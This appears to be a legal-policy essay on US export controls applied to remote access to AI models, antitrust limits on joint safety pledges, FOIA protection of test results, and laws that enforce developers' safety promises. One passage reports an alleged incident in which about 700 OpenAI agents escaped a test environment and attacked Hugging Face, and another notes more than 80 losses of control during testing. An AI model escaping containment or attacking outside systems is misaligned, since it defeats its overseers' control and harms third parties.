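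To reach ordinary users, Commerce has to treat access itself as an export or a release. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls that "a considerable stretch". When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that a foreign person's theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. A Fable user sees answers but never the weights, the design or the source code. BIS also published advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 on software that customers use over the internet. Companies have relied on them to conclude that remote use is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. The opinions were still on the BIS website when Lutnick sent his letter.

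BIS may revise its own opinions, but that cannot expand ECRA's scope. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright*, a judge who reached the question would interpret the statute independently. The judge would probably give more weight to a reading BIS had held consistently for years than to a new one first stated in a letter.

### Outputs and distillation

The theory about outputs would make it easier for the government to show a "release". The EAR define technology as information necessary for developing or using a controlled item, and some equipment and software for cyberattacks are controlled items. If Fable gives a foreign user instructions for building such a tool, Rozenshtein argues, the instructions may be controlled technology, and Anthropic has obviously released them to the user. Just Security had published a similar argument before the dispute, using the example of a model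 that writes code for a missile guidance system.

The argument seems sound for some outputs. An American engineer who emailed the same instructions to a foreign army would be subject to the rules even though the instructions were only text. But the argument fits the letter of 12 June badly. Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick named two models without saying which controlled items their answers would help anyone develop. Most of what people ask Fable has nothing to do with a controlled item. The Harvard Law Review essay adds that a user has at most potential access to an output the model has not yet produced, and BIS has said that potential access is not release.

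Rozenshtein acknowledges the gap. He says a ban on all foreign access also depends on the claim that Anthropic's filters worked so poorly that only a complete ban could keep the dangerous outputs from foreigners. He called the government's legal framework "facially plausible" three days after the letter, before Bloomberg had published the letter's text, but even then he doubted that remote use of a model was an export.

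Commerce could also rely on distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another company's model's answers to an enormous number of questions. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories copy its models' abilities this way. The government might argue that if enough answers can reproduce much of a model, access to the answers eventually amounts to access to the technology.

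The Harvard Law Review essay answers this with a comparison to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs and that people can hardly read. A determined programmer can reverse engineer object code into something like the original source code, yet the regulations do not treat giving object code to a foreign person in the United States as a deemed export. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make a chat with Fable a release of its weights.

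This reply is good but incomplete, because the exclusion concerns foreigners inside the United States, and sending object code abroad can still be an export. Distilling a model may also be much easier than recovering source code ever was. But distillation requires a very large number of answers, so the risk of it suggests a rule about bulk use and does little to explain why an engineer in Toronto needed a licence to ask a single question.

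Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could instead have published a control under a temporary category that BIS keeps for items not yet on its list, with technical criteria that every developer could read. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have listed and controlled some model weights, but the Trump administration declined to enforce it from May 2025 and formally removed it in November 2026. Sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act can reach some cloud services, but the Act protects "informational materials" from regulation, and a model's answers may well qualify.

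### Congress and remote access

Congress has not settled the matter. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026). The bill would amend ECRA to let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items as well as their export, including through licences and penalties. Senators Dave McCormick, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, had introduced a Senate version the month before. In their announcement, they said that ECRA "does not explicitly address remote access to controlled technology" (Office of Sen. McCormick (2025)).

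The bill had not become law by 18 November, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

Mayer Brown treats the bill as a sign that Commerce lacked the power it used in June. One chamber's vote is weak evidence of what a 2018 statute means, since legislators sometimes pass bills only to remove doubt. But BIS itself had urged Congress to pass the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the change, which is more awkward for the government.

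In November 2026, BIS issued an interim rule on remote access to advanced chips. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will give companies from China and certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power through a data centre (Jones Day, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026). WilmerHale doubts that ECRA authorises all of the rule.

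The new rule does not cover people who send prompts to a model, and it has a somewhat stronger legal basis than the June letter. BIS attached the requirement to chips, which are physically shipped, and treated switching a chip to a forbidden use as a transfer of that chip. A court could accept that reasoning and still reject the claim that Anthropic exports Fable every time the model answers a foreigner.

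### Why the June order did not prevent this

Trump signed his order on voluntary model testing on 2 June, ten days before Lutnick's letter. Section 3(c) of the order disclaims any mandatory licensing of new models, so the letter seems at first to contradict it directly. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that the order also gave Commerce only a consultative role in designing the classified tests.

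The export order did not legally contradict section 3(c), which limits only what officials may do under section 3, because Lutnick relied on ECRA instead. Even a disclaimer that covered export controls would have restrained Lutnick only until Trump changed his mind, and it could not have altered the statute.

In practice, the letter had much of the effect that the order had disclaimed. An export licence formally differs from permission to release a product because it concerns only foreigners, but a developer that cannot tell foreigners from Americans needs the licence to release its product to anyone.

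Kessler seemed comfortable with the effect on the voluntary scheme. When asked at the July hearing how the government could make the next developer come forward, he said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's pathway. OpenAI had already delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 in June at the government's request, with no public sign of an is-informed letter.

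The threat may be effective, but it does not make testing compulsory under the order. BIS would still have to satisfy ECRA and its own regulations each time it used an export control, and a refusal to join a voluntary programme does not show that a model is likely to reach the Russian army.

### What kind of promise Anthropic made

Anthropic's commitments are not licence conditions. A company that breaks the terms of a BIS licence violates the export regulations and may face penalties for that alone. Here BIS did not grant a licence. Lutnick withdrew the requirement to have one, leaving a letter that recorded what Anthropic had agreed to do. If Anthropic failed to report malicious activity, that alone would not break any export rule.

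The promises look slightly more like a contract than the Accord does, because this time the government gave something in return. But Commerce kept the right to take it back if "circumstances change", which could mean almost anything, and a court would struggle to measure a duty to "work diligently" on standards. Lutnick addressed the letter to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, but nothing made public shows that the company signed it.

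Anthropic's promises are best described as a pledge backed by a regulatory threat. A company that ignored the Accord would risk embarrassment, but if Anthropic broke its promises, it could lose its foreign customers and, for some time, its American ones too, as it did for 18 days in June. That gives Anthropic a strong reason to keep its promises whether or not they are legally binding.

Lutnick could not create a new power by reserving it in a letter, so to carry out the threat Commerce would again have to show that a model's use was an export and that the conditions of section 4817 or section 744.22 were met. Some broken promises might help Commerce show this. For example, if Anthropic hid an attack by Chinese intelligence officers, that would be good evidence of a risk of diversion, but merely ceasing to attend meetings about standards would not by itself be a ground for export controls.

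If a court held that remote access is not an export, most of the threat would disappear. Commerce could perhaps still control the weights, which would matter to Anthropic's foreign researchers and to any data centre abroad that held a copy. Apart from that, the commitments would become an ordinary pledge. No ruling on this question has appeared. Anthropic did not challenge the letter before Lutnick withdrew it, although one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued. Anthropic faced criminal penalties within 90 minutes, so disobeying the order would have been a risky way to test whether it was lawful.

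Keeping the promises does not protect Anthropic from renewed controls. Spencer Fane observes that Commerce set no criteria for bringing the controls back and offered no notice, hearing or appeal. The phrase "should circumstances change" would allow them to return whatever Anthropic does. The company warned in its share-offering prospectus that similar restrictions could recur, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*.

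On 30 June Anthropic also published a longer list of commitments, separate from those in the letter. It promised the government early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power and staff for joint research. It also promised to work towards a shared industry standard, which it called "voluntary". Lutnick's reservation refers to Anthropic's "commitments" without listing these details. An official could argue that the published list explains what the vaguer promises in the letter mean, and Anthropic could reply that it made those offers to the public and that Commerce never adopted them.

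The promise about "future models" goes furthest beyond the original controls, because Lutnick's letter of 12 June applied only to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic would arguably break that promise if it released a successor without consulting the government, but it would not need an export licence for the successor until BIS sent another letter or published a rule.

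## When keeping a pledge may break a federal statute

Anthropic made its June 2026 promises alone. Competitors who make a safety pledge together face an extra risk, because the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that restrain trade. In its charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building human-level AI first. OpenAI could probably withdraw legally on its own, but an agreement with the rival to withdraw would be the sort that antitrust law exists to prevent.

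An official's promise to keep a developer's test results secret can conflict with another statute, the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which requires agencies to release records on request unless an exemption applies.

### The steel case

The nearest precedent for an industry-wide White House pledge is the D.C. Circuit's *Consumers Union of U.S., Inc. v. Henry A. Kissinger* (1974). American steel imports grew more than tenfold between 1958 and 1968, and members of Congress proposed mandatory quotas. State Department officials instead negotiated with Japanese and European steelmakers, whose associations sent letters stating how much they intended to ship in each of the next three years. In 1972 they renewed the limits through 1974, affecting 85% of steel imports. GAO, the federal audit office, reported that consumer groups put the cost to American buyers at $500 million to $1 billion a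 year.

Consumers Union argued that the officials had bypassed the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which let the President restrict imports only after set procedures, often including public hearings. The court disagreed by two votes to one. Judge Carl McGowan reasoned that Congress had regulated only enforceable import limits, and nobody could enforce these. When producers shipped too much in 1969 and 1972, customs officers let the extra steel in, and the producers accepted lower limits for the following year. Since the President had not used the power Congress gave him, he did not have to follow the procedures attached to it. McGowan thought the President had only done what all presidents do when they warn an industry that the government will act if companies do not.

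Judge Harold Leventhal, dissenting, thought the lower limits showed that the arrangements had real force. He reasoned that foreign producers would not give up sales without getting something in return, and that their letters recorded a bargain in which they expected Washington to impose no quotas of its own. He would have let presidents appeal to an industry but not negotiate obligations outside the procedures Congress had set. Otherwise, he warned, a president could avoid those procedures by collecting detailed letters of intent from every industry. Leventhal probably described the commercial reality better than the majority did, but his test would leave courts to decide when a firm request had become an obligation.

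Neither court decided whether the steelmakers had broken antitrust law, because Consumers Union had permanently dropped that claim. But the district court, in an opinion that GAO reprints, declared that the executive branch could not exempt the arrangements from antitrust law, and that "very serious questions can and should be raised" about their legality. The D.C. Circuit did not say that the district court was wrong. It vacated the declaration because officials had never claimed to grant an exemption, which left nothing to decide.

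Congress then protected the steelmakers itself through section 607 of the Trade Act of 1974, now in Title 19 of the U.S. Code. The section freed participants from damages and penalties under federal antitrust law and similar state law. It covered only arrangements that companies had made at the Secretary of State's request before 3 January 1975 and that ended by 1 January 1975, so it did not protect other industries that received similar requests later.

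McGowan's reasoning helps the White House defend the Accord. Congress has set no AI testing procedure for the President to bypass, so even Leventhal might have had little to object to. His dissent would matter more if Congress passed a testing law and a president then privately negotiated a different scheme with developers.

The decision is less useful for defending the promises Anthropic made to the Commerce Department. McGowan stressed that officials could not penalize a steelmaker for exceeding its limit. Howard Lutnick, by contrast, had already restricted Anthropic's models and reserved the right to do so again. And because the antitrust claim was no longer before the court, *Kissinger* does not support the view that companies may lawfully act together whenever the White House may lawfully ask them to.

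### Why a president's encouragement gives no immunity

During the Depression, the National Industrial Recovery Act let the President approve industry codes and exempt conduct under them from antitrust law. The official in charge of the oil code wanted to stabilise the industry and approved several programmes under which large companies bought surplus gasoline that was pushing prices down. From early 1935 the large companies ran buying programmes without this approval. When prosecutors charged the companies with fixing prices, the companies replied that officials had known about the programmes and supported their aims.

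In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), the U.S. Supreme Court reinstated the convictions. Congress had provided one way to get an exemption, through a code and the President's approval, and the companies had not used it. Officials' knowledge or tacit approval did not exempt them. The Court added that even an approved programme became unlawful if companies continued it after the Recovery Act ended.

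Trump's signature on the Accord therefore gives the six companies no antitrust protection, even for the regular meetings they promised to hold. His support might well discourage the Justice Department from bringing a case while he is in office. But it does not bind state attorneys general, or customers and competitors, who can sue for three times their losses. A later administration could also prosecute, since the government generally has five years to bring criminal charges.

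### Joint safety work, from least to most risky

Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, such as price-fixing, as illegal per se, so the companies cannot defend them by pointing to good results.

**Sharing safety methods** carries the least risk. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* compares exchanges about model flaws, malicious uses and defensive techniques to sharing information about cybersecurity threats. The Justice Department and the FTC said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The risk increases if engineers also discuss their companies' training budgets, unreleased capabilities or launch dates.

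Developers have been more cautious than this suggests. They work together on safety mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Its director, Chris Meserole, testified that antitrust concerns had kept members from even discussing how to counter distillation, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division under Biden, says the law does not prohibit legitimate work on safety and security. He is probably right about most technical exchanges, but company lawyers have little to gain from approving contact with a competitor.

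**Agreeing on common audit standards** is usually lawful too, since it helps buyers compare products, but companies may use a standard to keep competitors out. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join a standards association and vote against plastic conduit. The Supreme Court refused to treat this as lobbying protected from antitrust liability. Smaller AI developers already fear being shut out in a similar way. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reported that Aidan Gomez, co-founder of Cohere, objected in September 2026 to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver".

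A standard can also do harm if it stops companies from exceeding it. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they worked together on cleaner exhaust technology and agreed not to do better than the law required, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*. The Accord's signatories would face less legal risk if they agreed on a minimum that each could exceed, let outsiders help write it, and chose their auditors separately.

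Agreeing to delay releases or training is by far the riskiest pledge. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that it resembles an agreement to limit output, which courts ordinarily condemn as per se illegal under antitrust law. A good motive may not make it lawful. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

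Felstead applies this to a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it, and others stop work on similar models. The antitrust risk is low if each company decides for itself and high if they all sign a pausing agreement. The risk is intermediate if each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, because one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product. A plaintiff would use the commitments, checks and penalties that make a pause credible as evidence of an agreement.

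David Lawrence, a former policy director at the Antitrust Division, takes a more favourable view. According to Clubic, he argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output in the long run and count as "ancillary restraints", which are limits that companies reasonably need for a larger lawful project. Courts judge these restraints under the rule of reason. The argument could work for two developers that delay a release while they jointly test a fix for a flaw in both their models. It is much weaker for a general agreement to train new models more slowly, because that delay doesn't serve a larger project.

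### Lawful routes

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act could fully protect an agreed delay. The section, set out in the U.S. Code's *Voluntary agreements and plans of action for preparedness programs*, lets competitors cooperate for national defence under government supervision. Ball and Frazier mention it only in passing, but it suits AI safety work better than most of the Act, and it has no expiry date. In 1975 Congress added what a memorandum in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library calls "a host of administrative procedures".

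1. The President, or a Senate-confirmed official acting for him, finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence or preparedness.
2. The official consults the Attorney General and the FTC chair at least ten days before approaching companies, and gets the Attorney General's approval to go ahead.
3. The official announces each drafting meeting in the Federal Register at least seven days ahead, chairs it and keeps a full transcript. The public may generally attend unless the subject is one that the law allows agencies to discuss in private, such as classified information.
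4. The official certifies in writing that the agreement is necessary. The Attorney General must also find that nothing less harmful to competition would reasonably achieve its purpose, and must publish that finding.
5. The Attorney General and the FTC monitor the companies. The agreement lapses after five years unless officials renew it.

Companies that follow the agreement then have a defence to federal and state antitrust claims, though they must prove they kept to its terms. The defence fails if the other side shows the companies acted in order to violate the antitrust laws. A delay that gave hospitals and power companies time to fix their software could fit section 708 quite well, because it would protect critical infrastructure. A general slowdown in AI research would be much harder to fit within the section.

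The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers less protection, which Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes as only partial. The Act requires courts to apply the rule of reason to qualifying joint research, and it limits plaintiffs to their actual losses if the companies notify the government within 90 days. It generally excludes agreements that restrict how participants market their own products, so it would not cover a promise to postpone a launch.

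In 2004 Congress extended the same benefits to organisations that develop standards through an open and balanced process, but not to the companies that take part in their work. Six chief executives who met privately to write an audit standard would not qualify in either capacity.

Companies can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, or ask the FTC for an advisory opinion. A favourable answer means the agency does not currently intend to sue. An answer often takes months, and it does not bind states or private plaintiffs, although a court may find the agency's reasoning persuasive.

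### Proposals for AI

Neither the Justice Department nor the FTC appears to have issued guidance on AI safety cooperation by early December 2026. In late 2024 they withdrew their general 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and in February 2026 they asked the public what should replace those guidelines. Felstead had suggested in Lawfare that new guidance could promise to judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason.

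In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes AI companies as seeking a broad exemption from Congress and regulators that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The difference matters because safety conversations may not need a waiver. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said his company was already talking to Anthropic and Google about safety without one.

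Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chair, was suspicious of companies that wanted both regulation and an exemption, which he said "sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, who heads the Antitrust Division, also thought existing law was adequate, but offered to meet any laboratory with a specific concern and was reportedly considering new guidance. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether an agreed slowdown needed special protection.

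The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), introduced on 23 July, would let companies exchange information about listed AI security risks, including weapons development and loss of human control. The bill, sponsored by the Democrat Adam Schiff and the Republican Jim Banks, would also let companies agree to delay the training or release of a model if they first sent the Justice Department a written notice describing the risk and the restriction. They would not have to wait for approval. The matching bill, the U.S. House's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), went to the Judiciary Committee, and Congress does not appear to have passed either version.

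To qualify for the protection, companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing a listed risk, with no more than an insubstantial part of the action serving any other purpose. That could be difficult, since almost any developer gains commercially when its closest rival waits. The Attorney General could also ask a court to stop a delay that seemed likely to increase the overall risk.

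The bill's exclusions are narrower than its sponsors suggest. *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office, lists price-fixing, market allocation and boycotts as unprotected, but in the bill that list limits only the exchange of information and assistance. A plaintiff challenging an agreed delay would have to rely on the purpose test instead.

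### Promises to keep test results secret

Trump's June 2026 order on voluntary testing calls for confidentiality and nondisclosure protections for developers, as Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* notes. Ball and Frazier warn that developers may stop cooperating if they expect leaks. But an agency cannot exempt records from the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) by promising to keep them confidential. In *Washington Post v. HHS* (1982), the government had promised scientific consultants that it would keep their financial disclosures confidential. The D.C. Circuit held that this promise alone did not exempt the disclosures, because agencies could otherwise avoid FOIA whenever they liked.

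A government promise of privacy can still help a company's information qualify for a statutory exemption from disclosure. Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the government has "obtained from a person". From 1974, courts usually required proof that releasing the information would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) and held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. The Court left open whether information could qualify without an assurance.

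After *Argus Leader*, a developer that gives CAISI its internal safety reports under a written confidentiality term has a strong claim to Exemption 4. The agency must also foresee harm from disclosure before it withholds a record, unless another law forbids the release. A developer could usually explain how a competitor or an attacker would use such a report.

CAISI's own findings are less protected from disclosure, because the government did not obtain them from anyone. In *Bloomberg v. Federal Reserve* (2010), the Second Circuit ordered the release of records about emergency loans to banks, partly because the Federal Reserve had generated the information itself. A CAISI score showing how often a model helped with a cyberattack looks similar, although parts of a report that revealed the developer's secrets could still be exempt. The Trade Secrets Act does not protect findings that fall outside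 FOIA's exemptions, because FOIA authorises their release.

Protection for test results could therefore depend heavily on the form of the testing agreement. Under a cooperative research and development agreement, federal law lets the laboratory protect commercially sensitive results for up to five years, even when the government produced them. An ordinary memorandum of understanding does not provide that protection. Other exemptions cover properly classified information and some internal advice, so results from the National Security Agency's classified tests would be much harder to obtain. None of the exemptions allows an agency to withhold records from Congress.

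### Two developers, one request and 60 days

Suppose two developers are each about to release a model that can break into hospital networks. A Commerce Department official asks both to wait 60 days so hospitals can patch their software.

If each developer independently considers the request and decides to wait, much as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6, there is no agreement between them and little antitrust risk. The official should avoid carrying messages between the two. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema operator sent the same demands to eight film distributors in a letter that named them all, and the Supreme Court allowed the inference that the distributors had agreed with one another by complying. An official who told one developer that the other would wait if it also waited could create similar evidence.

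Now suppose the developers call each other and agree on the 60 days. That is an agreement about when to sell competing products, and under *Socony-Vacuum* the official's request gives them no immunity. They could argue that the delay was short and tied to a specific danger, but a court might refuse to hear that defence. If customers proved that the delay had cost them $20 million by keeping prices high on older models, they could recover $60 million, and either developer might have to pay all of it. Neither developer could enforce the agreement against the other, because courts do not enforce contracts that violate antitrust law.

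Section 708 would probably take too long unless the government had prepared an agreement in advance. During the pandemic, the Federal Emergency Management Agency took about three months to go from its first public meeting on a medical supply agreement to a final text. A business review letter could be quicker if officials chose to hurry. In March 2020 the Justice Department and the FTC promised to answer pandemic-related requests within seven days of receiving the necessary information. Under the Schiff–Banks bill, the developers could send their notice and start the delay the same day, but they would have to prove its purpose if anyone sued.

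A lawful order to each company would largely remove the problem, because developers that each obey the same legal duty are not conspiring with one another. The official would need statutory authority to issue the order, but not to make a request.

The official's emails and notes about the delay would be agency records. If a journalist requested them under FOIA, Commerce could probably withhold the planned release dates under Exemption 4. Customers who sued could still obtain the dates, because FOIA exemptions do not stop a court from ordering the developers to hand over their own copies.

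## Laws that can hold a company to its pledge

A company that breaks a safety pledge can be liable under laws that aren't specific to AI, usually because of what it told people about the pledge. Laws against false statements protect customers, investors and government buyers. California and New York have also passed laws that make large AI developers' safety plans legally binding.

### Misleading customers

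Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Under a test the FTC set out in 1983, a company's claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers who are acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, and it does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone lost money.

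The FTC can accuse a company of misleading people if it breaks a promise that no law required it to make. In 2012 the FTC accused Google of misleading users of Apple's Safari browser about how it tracked them. One charge was that Google claimed to follow an advertising trade group's voluntary code while breaking it. Google paid $22.5 million without admitting liability.

Google had to pay only because it was already under an FTC order from an earlier privacy case. Section 5 carries no fine for a first violation. The FTC usually obtains an order, often lasting 20 years, that requires the company to stop, and can seek a fine if the company violates the order (just over $53,000 per violation in 2025). The agency used to make first offenders give up money through a different section of the Act, but the Supreme Court unanimously held in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) that it does not allow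 this. The FTC can still fine a first offender that breaks one of its specific rules, or that knowingly does something the agency has already condemned in a contested case. No such rule or case seems to cover AI safety pledges.

Timing is a bigger problem for anyone relying on the Accord. A company that sincerely promises to hire an auditor and then doesn't has not necessarily deceived anyone. The FTC would need a claim that was false when made, such as a promise the company never intended to keep or a web page that still advertised independent audits after the auditor had left. It would also have to show that buyers were likely to care. A hospital choosing a model to handle patient records might well care about an audit, but a student choosing a chatbot probably would not.

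Private citizens cannot sue under section 5, so the FTC alone decides whether to bring a case. Stan reports that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, attended the 3 December meeting where the companies agreed on their dates. He knows what they promised, but he may be reluctant to sue over a deal that his administration is promoting.

Every state has a law against deceptive business practices, and state attorneys general can enforce it without Ferguson's agreement. California's Unfair Competition Law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, even for a first offence. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court held that this law could apply to a company's public statements about its own conduct. Nike had defended conditions in the factories that made its shoes, partly through press releases and letters to universities.

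On 16 November 2026 California used the same law to sue OpenAI. In July, about 700 OpenAI agents allegedly escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face for two and a half days, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it developed and tested its models. In the complaint, quoted in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta calls the company's promises about safety and security deceptive. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major laboratory had identified. No court has ruled on the claims.

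OpenAI's potential penalty depends on what a court counts as a violation. The company told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the maximum penalty would be $200,000 for each defendant. Counting misleading statements instead could produce a far larger penalty. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld a $302 million penalty against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of more than 240,000 violations.

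California also claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, and that claim does not depend on any promise. In a separate suit, the Florida Attorney General's office accuses OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of falsely assuring users that ChatGPT was safe. Neither state needs the Accord to be binding, but new promises can add to the evidence. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026), OpenAI said after the Hugging Face attack that it was strengthening its controls on agents and testing them in more isolated environments. If it were not doing so, a prosecutor could treat that statement as deceptive too.

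### Misleading investors

Rule 10b-5, issued by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), forbids misleading statements in connection with buying or selling securities. Investors who sue must prove that the company knowingly or recklessly made a materially false or misleading statement, that they relied on it, and that it caused their loss. The SEC can sue without proving reliance or loss. The rule covers private share sales as well as those on a stock exchange, so it also applies to privately held developers.

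Courts often dismiss claims based on broad statements of values. In 2017 the Ninth Circuit rejected a suit by Hewlett-Packard investors over the chief executive's breach of the company's published ethics code, because such codes are "inherently aspirational". The Accord's signatories could make the same argument, particularly as the Accord has been described as a "statement of principles" (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*).

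Judges have been more receptive to lawsuits over a company's statements about what it is actually doing. After an explosion at a Massey Energy coal mine killed 29 people in 2010, investors sued over the company's statements about its safety record and the priority it gave to safety. A federal judge let the case go ahead, and it settled for $265 million.

A developer that lists its shares faces a stricter law. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue over a materially false statement in a registration statement, the filing that includes the prospectus, without proving the company knew it was false. Directors and the banks that sell the shares are also liable unless they can show they investigated properly. Federal law shields many corporate forecasts that come with adequate warnings, but not forecasts made in an initial public offering. Anthropic, which has published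 a prospectus, therefore has more reason than most signatories to describe its audit plans carefully.

Writing "we believe" only partly protects a company. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion can still mislead investors if the company omits facts that undercut the basis they would expect for that opinion. For example, a prospectus might say "we believe our controls meet the Accord" without disclosing that the company's safety staff had told its directors the opposite.

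If a developer sold 100 million shares at $50 with that sentence in its prospectus, and the price fell to $40 when the warning became public, damages under section 11 could reach $1 billion. The company could reduce them by proving that something else caused part of the fall. Investors must also show that they bought shares covered by that registration statement, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Slack Technologies v. Pirani* (2023). This can be very difficult once the company's other shares are trading on the same market.

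### Misleading a government buyer

An agency can make a pledge binding by writing it into a purchase contract. If the developer breaks that term, the agency may be able to withhold payment or cancel the contract. The False Claims Act adds liability if a company requests federal money based on a false statement that is material to the decision to pay, and the company knows the statement is false or recklessly ignores that possibility.

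The Justice Department enforces the False Claims Act, but a whistleblower can also sue on the government's behalf and usually receives 15% to 30% of the proceeds. A company that violates the Act owes three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each false claim. If an agency lost $10 million through false statements about audits, the damages alone would be $30 million. In 2022 the rocket maker Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million to settle a case in which its former head of cybersecurity accused it of misrepresenting how well it met the security terms of its federal contracts.

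A contractor's signature on the Accord does not make the Accord part of a contract, so most purchases would need an explicit clause. The government may still have trouble proving that the clause was material. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court called the materiality test "demanding" and said that if the government regularly pays a type of claim despite knowing that a requirement was violated, that is strong evidence that the requirement is not material. An agency would therefore weaken its case if it kept paying for a model that it knew nobody had audited.

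### The directors' duty to pay attention

The board committees that the Accord's signatories plan to set up could affect their directors' personal liability. Under Delaware law, which governs many large American companies, directors are liable for a failure of oversight if they act in bad faith, either by making no attempt to set up a system for learning about the company's central risks or by setting one up and knowingly ignoring its warnings. Shareholders bring these claims, known as *Caremark* claims after a 1996 case, on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company.

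In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder sue directors of the ice cream maker Blue Bell after contaminated products killed three people. The board had no committee for food safety and no regular process for discussing it. A developer that creates a safety committee makes such a suit harder to bring. But shareholders can often obtain the committee's minutes before they sue, and the minutes may show that directors received a serious warning and did nothing.

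Directors usually win these cases because bad faith is hard to prove. Delaware judges have also been reluctant to hold directors liable for mishandling a business risk if the company broke no law. Partly for that reason, the Delaware Court of Chancery in 2022 dismissed a claim against directors of the software company SolarWinds over a hack. Missing a date in the Accord breaks no law either. SpaceX's directors have further protection because the company is incorporated in Texas, which lets listed companies bar such suits by shareholders who own less than 3% of the shares.

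### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) may help a shareholder get past that last obstacle. It prohibits a large developer from violating its own published safety framework. Directors who knowingly allowed a violation could no longer argue that they had merely mishandled a business risk.

The Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers anyone who has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers", which, together with their affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Signing the Accord does not bring a company under the Act. Nvidia, for example, passes the revenue test, but the Act covers it only if it has trained, or started training, a large enough model.

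*California SB 53 September 2025* (State of California, 2025) requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risks. These are risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The framework must cover ten subjects, such as how the company decides that a model is dangerous, how it protects the trained model from theft and how it uses outside assessors. The legislature noted in the Act that major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily. It let developers decide most of the contents of their frameworks but required them to follow what they had written.

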